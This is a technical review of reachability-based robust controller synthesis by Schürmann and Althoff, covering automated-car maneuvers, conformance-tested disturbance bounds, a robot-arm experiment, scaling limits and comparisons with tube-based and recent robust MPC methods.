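For the same platoon maneuver, the combined controller produced much smaller final sets than the continuous feedback controller. Computing it took about one minute, which Schürmann and Althoff describe as around five times faster. However, the continuous controller's run had stopped at its iteration limit, so its five minutes partly depend on where they set that limit. The smaller final sets are the stronger result, especially since the combined controller had only 11 feedback variables. These variables are weights, and they give one constant matrix K because the platoon's dynamics do not change over time. Constant LQR gains had failed on this maneuver when all states had to follow a single reference.

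The car test repeated the one-second maneuvers with disturbances four times as large, up to 2 m/s² in acceleration and 0.08 rad/s in steering. The final sets of the left turn, the right turn and the straight maneuver all fit into the initial box after the permitted shift, so the car could chain them in any order. The generator controller had failed under these disturbances.

In the speed equation, the continuous feedback a = −10z, where z is the deviation in speed, produces 2 m/s² at the permitted deviation of 0.2 m/s. This is enough to cancel the largest disturbance and stop the deviation from growing further, and it is well below the car's limit of 9.81 m/s². The generator controller measured the state only ten times per maneuver, so the test does not separate the benefit of faster feedback from that of optimizing over reachable sets.

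Computing the left turn took about two minutes, compared with about ten seconds for the interpolation controllers. Reachability analysis during the feedback optimization took 70% of this time, while the reference trajectory and the planned inputs together took less than 2%. Schürmann still considers the combined controller the best choice in most cases, because it gives better control results than the generator and continuous feedback controllers and takes less time to compute than continuous feedback.

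Schürmann and Althoff also simulated the left turn 200 times with random disturbances. The trajectories covered almost the whole computed set in the position plane and a large part of it in the plane of speed and orientation. Every simulated state belongs to the true reachable set, so this coverage indicates that the over-approximation is not very loose. Some of the uncovered area may also be reachable, because random disturbances seldom produce the worst case.

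### Comparison with tube-based model predictive control

Tube-based model predictive control is an established way to handle bounded disturbances. It plans a path for the undisturbed system and uses an additional feedback law to keep the real state within a set around this path. As the set moves along the path, it forms a tube. The planner keeps the path far enough from the limits that the whole tube stays within them.

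Yu, Chen and Allgöwer (2011), in *Tube MPC Scheme based on Robust Control Invariant Set*, use a robust control invariant set as the cross-section of the tube. If the deviation from the planned path starts in this set, the feedback keeps it there forever, whatever the disturbance does within its bounds. They tested the method on an unstable system with two states:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5u,

dx₂/dt = −3x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.25x₂³ − 2u + w,

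with |u| ≤ 2 and |w| ≤ 0.1. Their invariant set is an ellipse that extends about 0.16 in x₁ and 0.045 in x₂ to either side of the path.

Schürmann and Althoff applied the combined controller to the same system, starting from a set that contained this ellipse. In less than 30 seconds, they computed a controller that brought all states into a small set around the origin. They concluded that their reachable sets were much smaller than the invariant set, and attributed this to using actual reachable sets instead of a tube of fixed size. The size comparison can only hold for the later reachable sets, because the initial one contains the ellipse.

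The sizes of the two sets are not directly comparable, because the final reachable set contains the possible states at one moment, whereas the invariant set bounds the deviation for all time. The sizes can differ considerably even under the same controller, so a reachable set that is smaller than an invariant set is not evidence of better control. In the constructed example with k = 0.5 and a state that starts exactly at zero, the reachable set has a half-width of 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, while the smallest invariant set has a half-width of 0.2.

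The ellipse is also larger than necessary. Yu and colleagues describe the conditions from which they derive it as conservative, and one can estimate the excess from their published gain. Near the origin, where the cubic term is negligible, integrating the absolute value of the system's response to a brief disturbance gives the largest possible deviation. For a deviation that starts at zero, as in their algorithm, this is about 0.039 in x₁ and 0.016 in x₂. The ellipse is roughly four times as wide in x₁ and three times as wide in x₂. Part of the combined controller's apparent advantage may therefore come from overestimating the other controller's deviation. Comparing reachable sets for both controllers, computed from the same initial set and at the same time, would be fairer.

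Some tube methods adapt the tube during optimization instead of fixing its size, as Schürmann and Althoff acknowledged in 2017. *Zonotope-Based Elastic Tube Model Predictive Control* (2025) does this by optimizing the scaling factors of zonotopes. Schürmann and Althoff still wrote in 2021 that no comparable method optimized the controller over the whole reachable set, mainly because most formal methods used fixed controllers. Predictive control has since moved closer to their approach. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) optimizes the planned path, the feedback and a bound on the error together. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) uses graphics processors to bound the linearization error and proves that the resulting reachable sets contain the true ones. Its method is meant to run in real time, whereas the combined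 controller needed two minutes of advance computation for a one-second turn.

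## What the guarantee depends on and what limits scale

The proof behind all four controllers is about a model of the machine. It holds for the real machine only under several conditions, and the computation it requires limits how large the model can be.

### Conditions of the proof

The disturbance must stay in the set W at all times, and the measurement error must stay in a second bounded set, V. A controller receives only the measured state, so Schürmann treats the measurement error as a disturbance that acts only on the control law. With the speed feedback a = −10z, for example, a sensor error of 0.06 m/s changes the acceleration by up to 0.6 m/s², and the reachable set must include this effect. For the interpolation controllers, the parallelotope must also enclose every possible measured state. Otherwise a measurement could fall outside the set for which the controller has inputs.

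The guarantee also depends on the search finding a controller. The search runs before the car drives, so if it fails, the engineer can leave the maneuver out of the automaton or try again with other settings. Failure does not prove that no safe controller exists. Even when the search succeeds, the controller may be only locally optimal. Schürmann and Althoff warn that the problem may have no solution if the user prescribes a final set instead of asking for the smallest one.

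The proof covers the system's behavior only up to the final time t_f. After a one-second turn, the car remains safe only if it has come to a stop or the online planner finds another verified maneuver that avoids other road users.

The implementation neglects rounding errors, according to a footnote in the dissertation's introduction. Interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, could account for them. They are usually far smaller than the centimeters that matter to a car, but a computed set that only just satisfies a limit does not strictly prove that the car stays within it.

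### Fitting the bounds to recorded drives

Engineers rarely know W and V in advance. Schürmann obtains them by conformance testing, which checks whether a model can explain recorded behavior:

1. Record the inputs sent to the real system and the states its sensors measure.
2. Choose initial bounds for the disturbance and the measurement error.
3. For each recording, search for disturbances and measurement errors within these bounds that make the model reproduce it exactly.
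4. If the search fails for any recording, widen the bounds or change the model, and repeat.

This version is called trace conformance. A weaker version, reachset conformance, only requires every measurement to lie in the model's reachable set. It is easier to check and still sufficient for safety.

For an automated car, Schürmann used more than 15 minutes of urban driving data and obtained these bounds:

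| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Disturbance of the acceleration | ±0.75 m/s² |
| Disturbance of the curvature | ±0.005 1/m |
| Error in measured speed | ±0.06 m/s |
| Error in measured orientation | ±0.004 rad |
| Error in measured position, each direction | ±0.02 m |

The steering input in this model is the curvature of the path, so its effect on the orientation grows with speed. At 15 m/s, the curvature disturbance can turn the car at up to 0.075 rad/s. The later test of the combined controller used 0.08 rad/s, which makes it more realistic for steering than the 2017 experiments, which used 0.02 rad/s.

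The model does not cover strong positive acceleration because the car's built-in controllers then shift gears, and Schürmann had no information about how those controllers work. The maneuvers therefore only hold the speed constant or brake, and below 1.2 m/s they use a separate braking model.

A finite number of drives cannot prove that the bounds will hold on the next one. If violations of bounds fixed in advance occurred at random, on average once every five minutes, a 15-minute recording would still contain none about 5% of the time. The evidence for the fitted bounds is weaker than this example suggests, because Schürmann chose them to match the same recordings. The recordings also provide little evidence about conditions they do not include, such as an icy road. Schürmann recommends widening fitted bounds by a safety margin, but does not mention one for the car.

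Conformance testing thus moves the problem of untested cases from the controller to the model. It is still useful because one set of recordings can support the guarantees of many controllers, whereas tests of a finished controller apply only to that one. If the bounds are violated, the proof no longer applies, but the feedback continues to work, so an accident does not necessarily follow.

### Planning around other vehicles

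Schürmann used the combined controller with the fitted model to compute about 16,000 one-second maneuvers, and mirroring the left turns brought the total to more than 30,000. The final sets of the regular maneuvers all fit into the initial box after the permitted shift and rotation, so the method can fill a large automaton without anyone having to tune each controller by hand.

The online planner has to choose a sequence of maneuvers. With around 400 maneuvers per starting speed, there are about 160,000 sequences of two maneuvers and about 4 · 10¹⁵ sequences of six. Schürmann's planner therefore first computes a reference path that ignores disturbances. It then considers only maneuvers whose acceleration or curvature is close to that of the path, and it looks two maneuvers ahead. To avoid other vehicles, it uses SPOT, a tool that computes all the areas they might occupy. In one scenario,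 these areas cover a car that cuts into the lane and makes an emergency stop.

The proof for each maneuver is available immediately, but the planner may take too long to find a safe sequence of maneuvers. Schürmann simulated four emergencies based on recorded traffic, and the planner found a collision-free sequence in each. Matching the maneuvers to the reference path took 1.19, 0.56, 1.6 and 9.5 seconds. In the slowest case, the maneuver lasted only 6.2 seconds. The car was traveling at 13.8 m/s and would have covered about 130 m before the plan was ready, but the vehicle ahead was 35 m away. Schürmann expects a faster programming language, parallel computation and a better computer to reduce these times.

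### A test on a real robot arm

The dissertation's hardware experiment used a Schunk LWA 4P, a lightweight robot arm with six joints. Each joint has an angle and an angular velocity, so the arm has 12 states. Its equations of motion are highly nonlinear, and Schürmann considered it infeasible to write them in the form the earlier methods need.

The experiment therefore used feedback linearization, an established technique in which an inner controller cancels the known nonlinear forces. It computes the motor torques

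τ = M(q)u + c(q, q̇) + g(q),

where q contains the joint angles, M describes the masses and inertias, c the forces caused by the motion and g gravity. If the model were perfect, the angular acceleration of each joint would equal its new input u. Friction and other errors make this only approximately true, and Schürmann represented them as bounded disturbances. Each joint then became a separate linear system with two states.

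To find the bounds, Stefan Liu, who worked with Schürmann on this experiment, recorded more than 33 minutes of motion on the real arm. The recordings included high speeds and changes of direction, where the friction model is least accurate. They yielded 497,880 test cases per joint, but every measurement started a new case, so neighboring cases overlap and provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate cases would.

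The recordings do not determine the bounds uniquely, because a larger disturbance bound can allow a smaller bound on the measurement error. Schürmann optimized the bounds and the feedback gains together to make the reachable set of tracking errors as small as possible. This gives tight bounds but leaves little margin for behavior that does not appear in the recordings.

The second joint shows how input limits affect the result. Its motor carries most of the arm's weight, which leaves ±7.27 rad/s² for control, compared with ±20 rad/s² for the other joints. Schürmann reserved ±3 rad/s² for the planned motion of every joint, leaving the feedback ±4.27 rad/s² on the second joint and ±17 rad/s² on the others. The optimized position gain was about 24 for the second joint and between 349 and 473 for the others, and the second joint's reachable set was much larger.

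Liu then ran a 25-second test motion ten times, with the controller updating its input every 4 ms. All of the roughly 62,500 measurements per joint lay inside the computed set. This is the best evidence that the bounds can hold on a physical machine, although it covers only one motion. Schürmann had continued the computation until the set stopped growing, so this tracking bound holds indefinitely, while those for the car maneuvers hold only up to a final time. The experiment does not show that the method can handle 12 coupled states, because the inner controller had reduced the problem to six systems with two states each.

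### How the cost grows with the number of states

Schürmann rates the four controllers as follows:

| Property | Convex interpolation | Generator interpolation | Continuous feedback | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline time, few or medium number of states | low | low | high | medium |
| Growth of offline time with many states | very high | low | high | medium |
| Online time | very low | very low | very low | very low |
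| Handling of nonlinear dynamics | good | medium | good | good |
| Robustness against disturbances | medium | medium | high | high |

These ratings come from a theoretical analysis and a few examples, not from a series of experiments with increasingly large systems.

All four controllers need reachable sets, and the time to compute them grows with the cube of the number of states. Doubling the number of states makes the computation take about eight times as long. For a box-shaped initial set, the combined controller's extended state vector has four times as many entries, which would multiply the computation time by 64 unless the software exploits its structure. The cubic estimate also assumes that the algorithm doesn't have to split the set to keep linearization errors small. Halving a ten-dimensional set in every direction would produce 1,024 pieces.

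Convex interpolation also solves a nonlinear program for each of the 2ⁿ corners, where n is the number of states. The number of corners grows exponentially with n, but Schürmann points out that the number of points grows faster in methods that divide the state space into a grid. With eight states, there are 256 corners, while a grid with 30 values per state has about 656 billion points.

Generator interpolation avoids the corners, and Schürmann describes its growth as polynomial, but this excludes the reference trajectory, which requires a nonlinear program with no known bound on its computing time. Schürmann argues that solvers usually find such trajectories quickly, and that if one undisturbed trajectory is too hard to compute, a whole set will be no easier. These are good reasons to ignore the reference trajectory when comparing the four controllers, but they don't make the complete algorithm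 polynomial. The main optimization in the continuous feedback and combined controllers also has no known bound on its computing time.

The row-by-row test removed the exponential growth from checking linear limits, but checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is still hard. Converting an outer zonotope with p generators in n dimensions into linear limits produces up to 2·C(p, n−1) limits, where C is the binomial coefficient. For 20 generators in ten dimensions, this is 335,920 limits.

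In *Scalable Computation of Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems*, Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff use a test that takes less computation. They try to write the inner zonotope's generators, and the offset between the two centers, as combinations of the outer zonotope's generators. If the absolute coefficients for each outer generator add up to at most 1, the inner zonotope is guaranteed to be contained. The test may miss some cases of containment. Maneuvers that start from a box avoid this difficulty, because a box in n dimensions has only 2n linear constraints.

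The largest maneuver example, the platoon, is linear and has only eight states, so none of the examples tests the claim that generator interpolation scales well.

### Extending the guarantee in time

Schürmann's reachset model predictive control, published in 2018, computes the controller while the system is running. To reduce computation, it optimizes only a reference trajectory, with slightly stricter limits, and takes the feedback from an LQR design with fixed weights. It then computes one reachable set for the result. If this set passes the check, the system follows the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the previous plan, which ends in a region where a known controller can take over. Safety therefore does not depend on finding a new plan in time, as long as a first safe plan exists.

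Schürmann tested this on a model of a chemical reactor with two states, concentration and temperature. The algorithm had 0.54 seconds to compute each new plan, and the slowest took 0.51 seconds. This is fast enough for a reactor whose input changes every 1.8 seconds, but a car at 20 m/s travels about 10 m in 0.51 seconds. Schürmann did not yet consider it feasible to also optimize the feedback online for fast nonlinear systems with many states.

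A safety net allows an unverified controller, such as one tuned for comfort or low energy use, to operate. A monitor predicts the reachable set under this controller, and a verified controller takes over before the system would become unsafe. The verified controller intervenes less often if it can succeed from a larger set of states. Schürmann therefore fixes the final set and works backward to find the largest possible initial set. The result must be an under-approximation, a set that lies inside the true one, because an over-approximation could include states from which the verified controller fails.

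For a guarantee that holds indefinitely, Schäfer and colleagues compute robust control invariant sets, which tube-based predictive control uses as the tube's cross-section. Their controller returns every state to the set after each time step and respects all limits in between. The algorithm starts from a zonotope and uses approximate reachable sets to enlarge it by repeatedly rescaling its generators. It then checks the final set with over-approximations, much as the combined controller does.

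Schäfer and colleagues report examples with up to 20 states, far more than the platoon has. But their controller keeps a system near a steady state, while the four maneuver controllers steer it to a distant target at a fixed time, so these examples do not show that the maneuver controllers can handle 20 states.

*Scalable Robust Controller Synthesis for Computing Safe Sets* (Gruber, 2024) uses such sets as the terminal region for predictive control and in safety filters, which change an unverified controller's input as little as possible. Gruber's filter can also update the estimated disturbance bounds during operation. It therefore depends less on old recordings, but new data still cannot rule out a larger disturbance later. Several of these methods are available in the AROC toolbox.

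### Recent robust controllers

Newer methods optimize the planned path and the feedback together, and some are fast enough to run online. They usually start from a single measured state, whereas the four maneuver controllers cover a set of starting states.

In *Robust Optimal Control Using Set-based Reachability Analysis*, Schäfer and Althoff alternate between improving the path and improving the feedback. They build on a method that only approximates the effect of disturbances and ignores linearization errors. Their version accounts for both and checks the limits with over-approximated reachable sets. The table shows how much this guarantee increased the cost of the planned path compared with the approximate method. The last column gives the increase when the feedback design weights are fixed in advance.

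| Example | States | Increase with the new method | Increase with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-spring-damper system | 2 | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.8% | 5.1% |

With larger disturbance sets, the increase under the new method was at most 1.9%. In 1,000 simulations per example, Schäfer and Althoff found no violations with their method. The approximate method violated limits in 20.5% of the runs for the mass-spring-damper system and in 6.7% for the unicycle. In these examples, the guarantee reduces performance only slightly but increases computing time. For the unicycle, one iteration took about 0.54 seconds instead of 0.10, and the method needs several iterations to plan three seconds of motion.

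*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, from ETH Zürich, reports much shorter times for larger systems. Planning 15 time steps ahead, one iteration took about 4 ms for a quadcopter with 12 states and 20 ms for a rocket landing with 17 states. For the rocket, 15 steps cover only 0.75 seconds. With 40 steps, or two seconds, an iteration took about 134 ms, longer than the 50 ms between control updates.

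However, the rocket controller lacks the full guarantee. To simplify the implementation, it sets the bound on the linearization error to zero and omits the end conditions that ensure a feasible plan at every later step. It also runs only one iteration of the optimization per update instead of continuing to convergence. A smaller example with four states, a pole balanced on a cart, uses the complete formulation. Even there, the bound on the linearization error comes from sampling, which can miss the worst case. A general-purpose solver took 5.4 seconds on average to solve the cart-pole problem to convergence. The 2026 work on graphics processors, with its proven error bounds, addresses this gap.

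Schäfer and Althoff's method and the ETH method describe the system only at sampling times, so neither proof rules out a violation between two samples. The unicycle can move up to 0.4 m in one 0.1-second step, far enough to clip the edge of an obstacle. Schürmann's reachable sets also cover the time between samples, which is partly why they take longer to compute.
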